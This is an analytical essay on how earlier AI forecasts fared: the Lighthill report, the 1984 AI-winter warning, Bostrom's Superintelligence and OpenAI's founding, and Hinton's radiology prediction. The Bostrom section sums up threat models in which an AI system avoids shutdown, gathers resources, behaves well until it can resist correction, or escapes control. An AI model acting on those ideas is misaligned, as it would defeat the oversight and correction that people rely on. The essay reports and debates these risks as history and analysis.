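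John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, made a similar objection in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill's categories left out what McCarthy considered the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and brains. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. McCarthy added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. His objection to the classification was good, but his reply to Lighthill's forecast was weaker, since knowing about the explosion did not give researchers a way round it. McCarthy conceded that some colleagues had published predictions that proved mistaken and called the field "only moderately successful". He also lost a £250 bet on better computer chess by 1978.

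The other three replies, from British academics, differed in how far they agreed with Lighthill. The computer scientist Roger Needham broadly agreed with him, but thought it would be disastrous either to refuse AI support or to give it privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical psychologist at Edinburgh, agreed with much of the criticism and saw AI's main value in the study of human thought. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland gave the fullest defence of category B, which he renamed "basic research". He argued that the failure of wild forecasts had no bearing on the merit of researchers' achievements. But he also thought that most British work was about seven years behind the best American laboratories, and that Britain had too few good researchers to spend £1 million profitably straight away.

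### How far the report caused the cuts

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one popular histories often make, that Lighthill ended British support for AI and started a worldwide "AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up. According to Haigh, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. Agar claims only that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite strong. Agar also argues that Lighthill's criticisms followed from his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. The council's influence and Lighthill's own views are compatible explanations, since a council that wants a particular answer can choose a reviewer likely to give it.

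If the council would have withdrawn the money whatever Lighthill wrote, his report had no value as information for that decision, and citing it was a symbolic use of research. But the council may not have fully made up its mind. In 1972 a panel of its computing committee had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Flowers also planned a group, including Sutherland, to discuss Lighthill's findings. In May 1973 eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers about the report, which suggests they thought the matter was still open to argument.

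A study by James Fleck, which Agar cites, found that Michie's laboratory had also made enemies in other departments through its publicity and its emphasis on research over teaching. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had let the university reorganise its AI work successfully "while Michie moved to the sidelines". He was not a neutral witness, but his remark fits the view that the report helped people do something they already wanted to do.

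The report's influence is easier to see outside Edinburgh. An introduction to the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* says the report provoked a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody attempted another major British initiative until 1982. The council did not need this wider loss of confidence if it only wanted to stop funding one laboratory, so the report probably deserves more of the credit or blame for it. The amount of funding lost is hard to establish, partly because it would include funding for projects that researchers never proposed.

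The case that the Lighthill report affected AI outside Britain is weak. American military funding did become more restrictive, but Haigh traces this to Vietnam-era concern in Congress about military influence over universities. The AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978.

### Accuracy after ten years and after fifty

Lighthill was mostly right about the technology over the following decade. No general-purpose intelligence appeared, and the programs that attracted industry in the early 1980s were expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists in a narrow subject, much as Dendral had. Mathematicians studying the difficulty of computing problems also showed that many of the field's central tasks were as hard as he had suspected. He was wrong about the field itself, which grew instead of splitting up, though he told an interviewer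 in 1986 that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

After fifty years, Lighthill's pessimism looks much worse. He described handwriting recognition as "completely out of reach", spending on the recognition of ordinary speech as wasted, and the prospects for commercially useful translation as poor. Computers now do all three routinely. More importantly, a single model trained on a very large body of text can translate, write software and prove theorems, which is very close to the general system he thought researchers should stop expecting.

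Marking Lighthill wrong on a date he refused to discuss would be unfair. The greater fault was using a 25-year forecast to judge basic research, whose benefits can take longer to arrive. Today's systems are trained networks of simulated neurons, while the leaders of AI in 1973 mostly preferred to program explicit rules of logic, so AI's eventual success does not vindicate his opponents' methods either. Lighthill had discussed neural networks under category C, which he wanted the council to support. More money for category B might have done little to bring modern AI closer.

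### What the cuts cost

Britain's later change of course is the best evidence that it lost something. In September 1982 the council, by then renamed, held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and the findings became part of the Alvey programme, the national computing research effort launched in 1983. Agar records that in October 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

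The funders' later reversal does not show that their first decision was a mistake. Expert systems looked commercially promising in 1982, as nothing in AI had in 1973. They were also closer to the practical work Lighthill had endorsed than to the research he had condemned, so their success partly supported him. But Britain lacked people who could build on the change. Sutherland had warned in 1972 that underfunding basic research would leave the approved categories short of trained workers, and rebuilding a research community takes years.

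The loss to the world was probably small, since by Michie's estimate the American effort was already at least twenty times the size of Britain's. Sutherland proposed a cheap alternative for Britain, which was to send students to the United States, support a few able researchers for five to seven years and give them a PDP-10. This would have made sense even if the council thought a breakthrough unlikely, because preserving the skills would have cost little compared with starting again.

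Given what people knew in 1973, the council was right to give no weight to forecasts like Simon's and had good reason not to spend heavily. It had much less reason to let a 39-day survey by an outsider damage confidence in a whole area of basic research. The Lighthill report was probably useful for the large spending decision, if the council had not already made up its mind, but it was probably harmful for the smaller decision about keeping a base of expertise.

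### The 1984 warning of an AI winter

Eleven years later, during the expert-systems boom, American researchers issued a warning that was more accurate over the short run and had less effect. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In it, Drew McDermott of Yale described the "AI Winter" as a worst case five years away: the US military's Strategic Computing programme and Japan's rival "fifth generation" project would fail, start-ups would collapse, large companies would lose interest and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. He did not think this, or even a milder version, was very likely. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, gives the usual version, in which Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned the meeting that enthusiasm was out of control,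 but Minsky was not on the panel.

Schank was more worried and described how a collapse might happen. He said large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. The groups would disappoint, and company presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials. Other panellists doubted this. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University thought disappointed customers would become better informed rather than walk away. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the US military's research agency, expected some failures but thought government funding would probably grow.

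Much of the worst case soon happened. The market for Lisp machines, computers specialised for AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and Strategic Computing cancelled new AI spending in 1988. Haigh writes in a Communications of the ACM column that investors stopped funding start-ups and some corporate groups survived under other names. In another column there, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, he calls this the real AI winter. Senator writes in *Implications for AI Research* that the damage also reached academic research.

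There is little sign that anyone prepared because of the warning. Ohlander was "not sure that a lot can be done" to soften a downturn. The clearest example of caution in the transcript came from an audience member whose large company had a four-person AI group. The group was choosing modest projects and trying to drop the term "AI", but it had started doing so before the discussion, so the panel did not prompt the change.

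No funding body was waiting for the panel's answer, as one had been for Lighthill's, and many of the people who could have slowed the boom were profiting from it. The warning was potentially most useful to students. One mathematician in the audience recalled the glut of mathematics PhDs in the late 1960s and advised young researchers to be ready to call themselves computer scientists. Keeping a second career open took so little effort that it would have been sensible even if McDermott had been right that a winter was unlikely.

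## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the founding of OpenAI, 2014 to 2015

Few people seem to have acted on the 1984 warning of an AI winter, but some readers of *Superintelligence* (2014) acted within months of its publication. In the book, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people might cause human extinction. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it in August 2014, and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, did so early in 2015. By the end of 2015 Musk had given $10 million for research on making AI safe, and he and Altman had founded OpenAI with the private aim of building the first general AI themselves.

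### What Bostrom predicted

Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any goal, including one that nobody wanted it to have. Whatever the goal, the machine would usually be more likely to achieve it by avoiding shutdown and gathering resources, some of which people need. Once it passed human level, it might improve so quickly that the machine, or whoever controlled it, gained lasting power over everyone else. People would therefore have to learn how to control such a machine before building one, but developers racing each other might neglect that work.

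Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a best-seller. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarised its thesis as the claim that advanced AI might be more dangerous than every earlier threat from technology, even nuclear weapons. In a long review, the AI developer Ben Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom wanted advanced AI to be heavily regulated, and perhaps restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers.

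Nobody can score most of these claims yet:

| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines can far exceed people at nearly every mental task | Partly borne out: AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated specialists, but it does not lead in everything |
| Developers will race to be first | Borne out |
| Racing will make developers neglect safety | Disputed, because nobody can observe the same developers without rivals |
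| A machine that passes human level may improve extremely fast | Open: the claim concerns a later stage than the progress seen so far |
| A weak machine may behave well until it can resist correction | Hard to test, because good behaviour today fits both the claim and its opposite |
| A superintelligence that nobody can control would probably destroy humanity | Open |

Bostrom put no overall probability on catastrophe, so his main warning has no Brier score. He also gave few dates, relying mostly on surveys of AI researchers for timing. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* reports that many of those researchers saw a substantial chance that, within 10 to 40 years, machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Twelve years later, only the low end of that range has passed. One of his few statements that graders can check was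 that programs for the board game Go might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. A program from Google's DeepMind did it in two to three years.

### Musk's money for safety research

On 3 August 2014 Musk tweeted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. The following January he attended a conference on the future of AI held by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit. The institute also issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. On 15 January CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that Musk advised, announced his $10 million gift to the institute.

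Nearly 300 applicants asked for grants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists some of the 37 teams selected that July to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Three of the projects tried to get AI systems to learn what people want by watching what they do. Another, led by Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American AI association, studied how a system could recognise that it was failing in an unfamiliar situation. Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Cambridge centre won £1 million between them, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

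The book probably deserves only part of the credit for this money. Musk explained that "all these leading AI researchers" were saying safety mattered and that he agreed with them. Citing researchers was also more persuasive in public, so his explanation doesn't rule out Bostrom's influence. But Musk had been worrying about AI for two years before he read the book. It may have mattered more to the researchers who signed the letter, some of whom would have hesitated to publicly endorse a fringe concern. In Weiss's terms this would be conceptual use, which is plausible here but hard to document.

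The gift was a good decision given what Musk could know in 2015. The number of applicants showed that capable people were ready to do the work, and $10 million was a small sum for him. Even a reader who thought Bostrom had exaggerated the danger tenfold could have endorsed the gift.

### From regulation to a rival laboratory

In his essay *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine could destroy humanity without being hostile, just as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands without wishing them any harm. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. Altman's first response to the danger was to ask for regulation.

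Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates to the first week of March, proposed that governments should:

- watch for groups making progress, and have companies show regulators their systems' abilities from time to time
- require safeguards past a certain point, such as computers with no network connection and human approval for each round of self-improvement
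- pay for research by groups that complied, especially safety research

He also wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he thought so much would depend on the first superhuman machine. That belief gives anyone who considers himself one of the good guys a reason to build one.

Less than three months later, Altman had drawn that conclusion. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

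On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, and safety was to be "a first-class requirement". In the same email he suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way to release a letter he had been preparing in favour of regulation. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

Musk had also sought regulation. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Musk urged President Obama to regulate AI at a private meeting in May 2015. Musk came away thinking that Obama understood the risk but would do nothing about it. Both men had therefore sought government supervision of AI before they decided to build it, although one meeting and one blog post were a limited effort.

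OpenAI's public statement was much milder than Altman's essays. OpenAI (2015) announced on 11 December that it would be a non-profit with $1 billion in commitments, and that it would not need to make money and would be inclined to publish its work. It came closest to Bostrom's warning in remarking that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the copy that the Future of Life Institute posted the same day, says AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's current page omits "safely".

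### An objection from a reader of the same arguments

OpenAI's founders wanted to make AI safe by spreading it widely. Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI* quotes Altman's hope for AI available to everyone and "not a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Musk and Altman reasoned that if many people had systems of similar strength, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

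OpenAI's plan addresses the danger of somebody monopolising AI, but it does little about Bostrom's main worry, that nobody might be able to control the machine at all. Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, pointed this out six days after the launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex. He compared the plan to ending a nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for a bomb that tends to explode on the workbench. He also complained that people kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, as though it were a microwave, in a passage that the Future of Life Institute reprinted.

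Someone sent Musk the essay on 2 January 2016, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. He added that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup", in an email that Internal Tech Emails reproduces from the later court case. Alexander's criticism had reached the people who could act on it, but it probably did not change the plan, since Altman had already said in his June email that he expected discussions about which work to keep private.

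### What else led to OpenAI

Musk's quarrel with Google began before the book was published. According to Isaacson, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, persuaded Musk in 2012 that AI could threaten humanity. Musk then put $5 million into DeepMind so he could watch what it was doing. At his birthday party in 2013, he argued about the danger with Larry Page of Google, who saw nothing wrong with machines replacing people and called Musk a "specist". Late that year, Musk tried to raise money to stop Google buying DeepMind. He failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out.

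Musk told much the same story under oath in 2026, at the trial of his 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He testified that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he arrived at the design by asking what the opposite of Google would be and answering "An open-source non-profit." This account suited his legal case, which depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity, but other evidence supports it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence filed before the trial in which Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. Altman named Google as the rival in his first email, and the 2015 emails that the parties had released by the end of 2024 do not mention Bostrom.

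In February 2016 Musk told colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. DeepMind did not create one in that time, though a 10% forecast is not badly wrong when the event fails to happen. Musk added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule is sensible if overestimating a rival only wastes some effort, but bad if hurrying makes the rival hurry too.

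Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligent AI for years before Bostrom's book, may also have influenced the founding of OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funded, in a tweet quoted by Smoking Robot (2023). Altman was answering a fierce critic and may have been teasing him. But Alton's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute Yudkowsky had founded, was among the people Altman thanked for reading drafts of his 2015 essays. If these accounts are right, people warning about AI helped to start both DeepMind and OpenAI, which set out to beat it. Yudkowsky has said that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

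Ordinary commercial competition was also well under way. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to the whole team, and he and Musk raised everyone's pay by $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion instead of $100 million so that OpenAI wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

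Rivalry with Google is the best-documented cause of OpenAI's founding. Warnings about AI explain why Musk and Altman thought it mattered so much who built advanced AI first. Bostrom's book was one of several sources of that belief, and it probably influenced Altman more than Musk. OpenAI would quite likely have existed in some form without the book. Its founding is much harder to imagine without the combined influence of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hassabis, because Musk's original complaint was that Page didn't care about the danger of AI.

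### The case that the warning did good

Research on controlling advanced AI needs trained people and takes years to produce results. In 2015 hardly anyone worked on it, and Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that many senior intellectuals had not heard of the recent thinking about superintelligence. The grants brought established professors into the subject seven years before ChatGPT made it urgent. Britain's experience after the Lighthill report suggests that it is hard to create a research community at short notice.

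On this view, OpenAI's founding was also an improvement, or at least no great loss. Google already owned the leading laboratory, Facebook was bidding for researchers, and Page had said that he didn't mind if machines replaced people. Other companies would have entered the field anyway, so it was better that some took the danger seriously, as OpenAI did. It put a non-profit board in charge, and Altman told Musk that November that it planned to require the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. A field led entirely by people who had never read Bostrom might have spent nothing on safety until something went wrong.

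### The case that it recruited the founders of a race

The opposing case starts from Bostrom's own claim that the first superintelligence might determine the future. If that is true, being first is worth almost any sacrifice, and the people most convinced of the danger have the strongest reason to hurry. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), reprinting the New York Times, describes the result as a paradox in which those most worried about AI are among the most determined to build it, each believing that only they can keep it safe.

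The same reasoning led to more competitors. Seven leading figures at OpenAI left and founded Anthropic, and Musk started another company, xAI, telling Isaacson that he needed "to focus on making AI safe". By May 2026 all three firms were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Musk testified that AI would end up "killing us all" if profit-seekers had a hand in it, then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The judge remarked that Musk, despite the risks he described, was creating a company "in the exact same space", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

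Competition also weakened the safeguards that were supposed to make OpenAI different. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A former safety employee and a former board member were among the witnesses who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for raising safety concerns about Musk's plans, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict did not settle these questions, because the jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

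### One warning and two readers

Both cases can be partly right, because the same warning can help someone who has one option and mislead someone who has another. As an invented example, suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and the loss would be $100 billion, a figure that is far too low but keeps the sums simple. Two people who thought the chance was 0.1% read a book that persuades them, correctly, that it is 10%.

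One example is a donor who can spend $10 million on research that would reduce the risk by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%. At a risk of 0.1%, the research would have saved only $1 million on average and not been worth funding. At 10%, it saves $100 million on average, so the book improves the donor's decision by $90 million after subtracting the cost of the research.

The other is a founder who can spend $1 billion on a new laboratory. The founder expects a careful laboratory to build superintelligence first and reduce the risk from 10% to 8%. That would cut the expected loss by $2 billion, so founding the laboratory looks worthwhile. But if the new rival makes everyone hurry, the risk might rise to 12%. The founder would then have spent $1 billion and raised the expected loss by $2 billion, and would have done neither without the book.

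The cost-loss model's threshold for acting is C/(rL), where r is the fraction of the loss prevented. The donor's r is small but positive. The founder's r is negative, so no probability of disaster can justify acting. A more alarming forecast would make the mistake worse, because at 20% the same laboratory would look even more worthwhile and would add $4 billion to the expected loss. If the founder is right about the laboratory, though, the book is worth $1 billion to that decision, more than ten times its value to the donor.

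Musk was both of these readers in the same year. Before founding OpenAI, he and Altman needed one forecast of the danger if they started a laboratory and another of the danger if they didn't. Bostrom's discussion of racing gave them a reason to suspect that a new competitor would add to the risk. In the 2015 emails released by the end of 2024, neither man considers whether OpenAI would cause Google to speed up. Their fear of Google was reasonable given what they knew, but leaving out that question was a serious omission, especially for people who thought human survival was at stake.

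### Evidence that would help to decide

The roughly 260 applicants who were turned down for safety grants are a natural comparison group. If those who narrowly missed out carried on with safety research anyway, the money changed little. If most of them went back to other subjects while the winners stayed and trained students, the grants created part of the field early. Working out how much the book contributed would require testimony or letters from the people who signed the open letter.

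The most useful documents for judging whether the book led to OpenAI would be Altman's letters and drafts from before May 2015. These would include his exchanges with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and whom Altman thanked most warmly for comments on the essays. Plans for a laboratory made before Altman read Bostrom would count against the book's influence, as would evidence that the researchers joined for the colleagues and the freedom to publish, with little thought of extinction.

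Whether OpenAI made AI arrive sooner depends mostly on how Google responded to it. According to Isaacson, Google released its chatbot Bard only after OpenAI had released GPT-4, which suggests that competition affected when the public got such products but is weaker evidence about the pace of the underlying research. Google's internal budgets and release plans from before and after OpenAI's main announcements would be better evidence. If Google repeatedly spent more and released sooner in response, Musk and Altman helped bring forward the danger they had set out to reduce. If its budgets and plans hardly changed, OpenAI added one more developer, careful or careless, to an existing race.

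## Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, 2016

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would soon be better than these doctors at interpreting X-rays and other medical images. Unlike Bostrom's warning, Hinton's advice specified what to do, so it is possible to estimate the harm that following it would have done.

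### Five years, perhaps ten

Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). He said there were already plenty of radiologists, and compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He repeated the forecast to Mukherjee (2017, *AI versus MD*), but allowed that "it might be ten years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling.

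Gans now separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work, which he knew much less about.

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In May 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Two months later, in an interview that appears in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had expected AI to interpret most images within five years, with radiologists checking its work. He thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", which would move the forecast to about 2031, though he would not commit to that date.

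This narrower version makes the prediction look better, but not the advice, which made sense only if reading images was most of the job. Hinton has since admitted that he thought it was. In a June interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he explained that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and spent all day interpreting scans. He still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but did not know whether there would be fewer radiologists.

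### How well AI reads images

Hinton was right within a year on a narrow test. A 2017 model, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

But most of these models look for one condition in one type of image, and about 60% concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. Developers tend to train and test them on clear images with an unambiguous diagnosis. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

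Test results for earlier software had been misleading. US regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which it seemed to help radiologists find more cancers. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 43 clinics found that the seven using it did 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer.

Newer systems have done better. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial is good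 evidence that AI improves mammography, but it tested radiologists working with AI, so it can't show that AI does better alone.

Hinton's five-year claim was therefore right for some diseases on test images and wrong for radiologists' reading as a whole. He gave no probability, but if "completely obvious" meant 95%, the broad claim gets a Brier score of about 0.90, close to the worst possible. The ten-year version is still in dispute. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", then argues that AI isn't ready to.

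### Demand for radiologists

The claim that the world needed no more radiologists was much more clearly wrong. The number working in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs there, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

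Hinton has named the Mayo Clinic as a place where AI already helps doctors interpret images. The clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists were still in demand in November 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. However, the article's figure of a 600-person shortage in the San Francisco area refers to the technologists who operate the scanners, not radiologists.

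AI did not necessarily cause this demand. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* lists early retirements, rising numbers of scans and stagnant funding for training places among the causes of the shortage. AI could be reducing the work needed for each scan while other changes increase the total workload.

### Why better reading did not mean fewer radiologists

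A 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Works in Progress, found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught. Halving their reading time with AI would have freed 18% of the working day, enough for about 22% more scans if their other work grew in proportion. American caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have used up the time saved.

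The 36% may be too low for the kind of radiologist Hinton had in mind. A reader of the article objected that the figure averages in teaching and hands-on procedures, which not every radiologist does. The same tool would let a radiologist who spends 70% of the day reading scans read 54% more of them, and a hospital might then need fewer radiologists.

Demand also tends to grow when scans become cheaper or quicker. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and hospitals did not lay off radiologists.

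Law and insurance are further obstacles. The maker of a tool that assists doctors need only show that it matches products already on the American market, while the maker of a tool that works alone must also show that it will reject scans it can't handle. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, because one fault could harm many patients. These obstacles may not last. The maker of one autonomous eye-screening tool already compensates clinics for the tool's errors.

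Hinton partly blamed his mistake on the medical profession's conservatism. That may explain slow adoption, but anyone forecasting jobs has to consider how employers, insurers and regulators will behave as well as what the technology can do. The same technical progress can also have opposite effects on employment in different occupations. Hinton now expects AI to replace all call-centre workers, because he thinks cheaper calls won't create much extra demand.

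Much of this could have been known in 2016. The study of radiologists' time was four years old, and radiology had recently switched to digital images. For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors looked into what radiologists do and concluded that people would still have five roles in medical imaging, including choosing the image and overriding the machine. Hinton's forecast about reading images was reasonable for an expert in neural networks, though too confident. His advice to stop training radiologists required knowing more about the rest of their work, which he could have learned by spending an afternoon with a few more of them.

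### What medical students did

Several surveys have asked medical students whether AI put them off radiology. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey that recruited through medical schools and social media. It also summarises a Canadian survey whose organisers approached students at all 17 of the country's medical schools, according to Ridley's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*. Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* reports an American survey in which Reeder and Lee asked students to rank specialties with and without the influence of AI. Smaller or more recent surveys come from São Paulo (*Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*), the German-speaking countries (*Counting coins in the dark*,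 Seng, Breit and colleagues, 2025) and Canada again (summarised by the software vendor RT Medical).

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, published 2019 | 322 students | AI discouraged one in six of those interested in radiology from applying |
| UK, published 2020 | 484 students at 19 schools | 49% were less likely to consider radiology because of AI; 27% disagreed |
| US, February to April 2020 | 463 students at 32 schools | 21.4% would have ranked radiology first without AI's influence; 17.7% did with it |
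| São Paulo | 101 students | 26 had considered radiology, and 11 of them dropped it because of AI |
| Germany, Switzerland and Austria, January 2024 | 1,184 students at 21 universities | 33% named AI as a deterrent; 62% named lack of patient contact |
| Canada, 2026 | 401 students and residents | Of those drawn to radiology, AI discouraged 33% and encouraged 13% |

The American survey is the most informative because students reported how they would have ranked radiology without AI. About 17% of those who would have ranked it first ranked another specialty first instead. However, students had to imagine what they would have preferred without AI, and their rankings in medical school may not match the specialties they later entered.

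The other figures need more caution. Students who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and only 1.7% of those eligible answered the German-language one. Seng and colleagues say that AI discouraged 33% of their respondents, but their question was about what respondents believed put medical students off, not what had put the respondents off personally.

These surveys also cannot separate Hinton's influence from everyone else's. AuntMinnie's *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?* reported that Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, two American health researchers, also predicted in 2016 that machine learning would disrupt medicine within "years rather than decades". Sit and colleagues blame prominent computer scientists and venture capitalists in general, with help from the popular media.

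Training programmes did not follow the advice. American applications dipped after 2015 and then recovered, according to RT Medical, which gives no figures. In 2025 programmes offered a record 1,208 places, 4% more than the year before. In 2026 they offered 1,241 and filled 97.6% of them, down from 98.4%, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). By these figures, they still took on about 20 more new trainees than in 2025.

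When nearly every training place fills, another student usually takes the place of one who is put off. Hinton's forecast can therefore explain very little of today's shortage of radiologists in the United States, though it may have changed who became a radiologist and how strong the applicants were. It most clearly hurt students who would have enjoyed radiology but chose something else. By 2025 radiology was the second-highest-paid medical specialty in the United States.

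### What a training cut would have cost

Hinton had a good reason to want early action, because radiology training takes five or six years after medical school. A doctor who started in 2017 would qualify in 2022 at the earliest, after Hinton's first deadline. A radiology resident who wrote about the forecast in The New Republic was a third-year undergraduate when Hinton made it and was still in training eight years later. But the long training also means that a mistaken cut in trainee numbers would take years to reverse.

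Suppose American programmes had 1,000 places a year, took nobody from 2017 to 2021, and reopened once the five-year forecast had failed. By the end of 2026 the country would have 5,000 fewer radiologists. If employers tried to replace them all, the number of advertised jobs would rise by two thirds from the 7,469 advertised in May.

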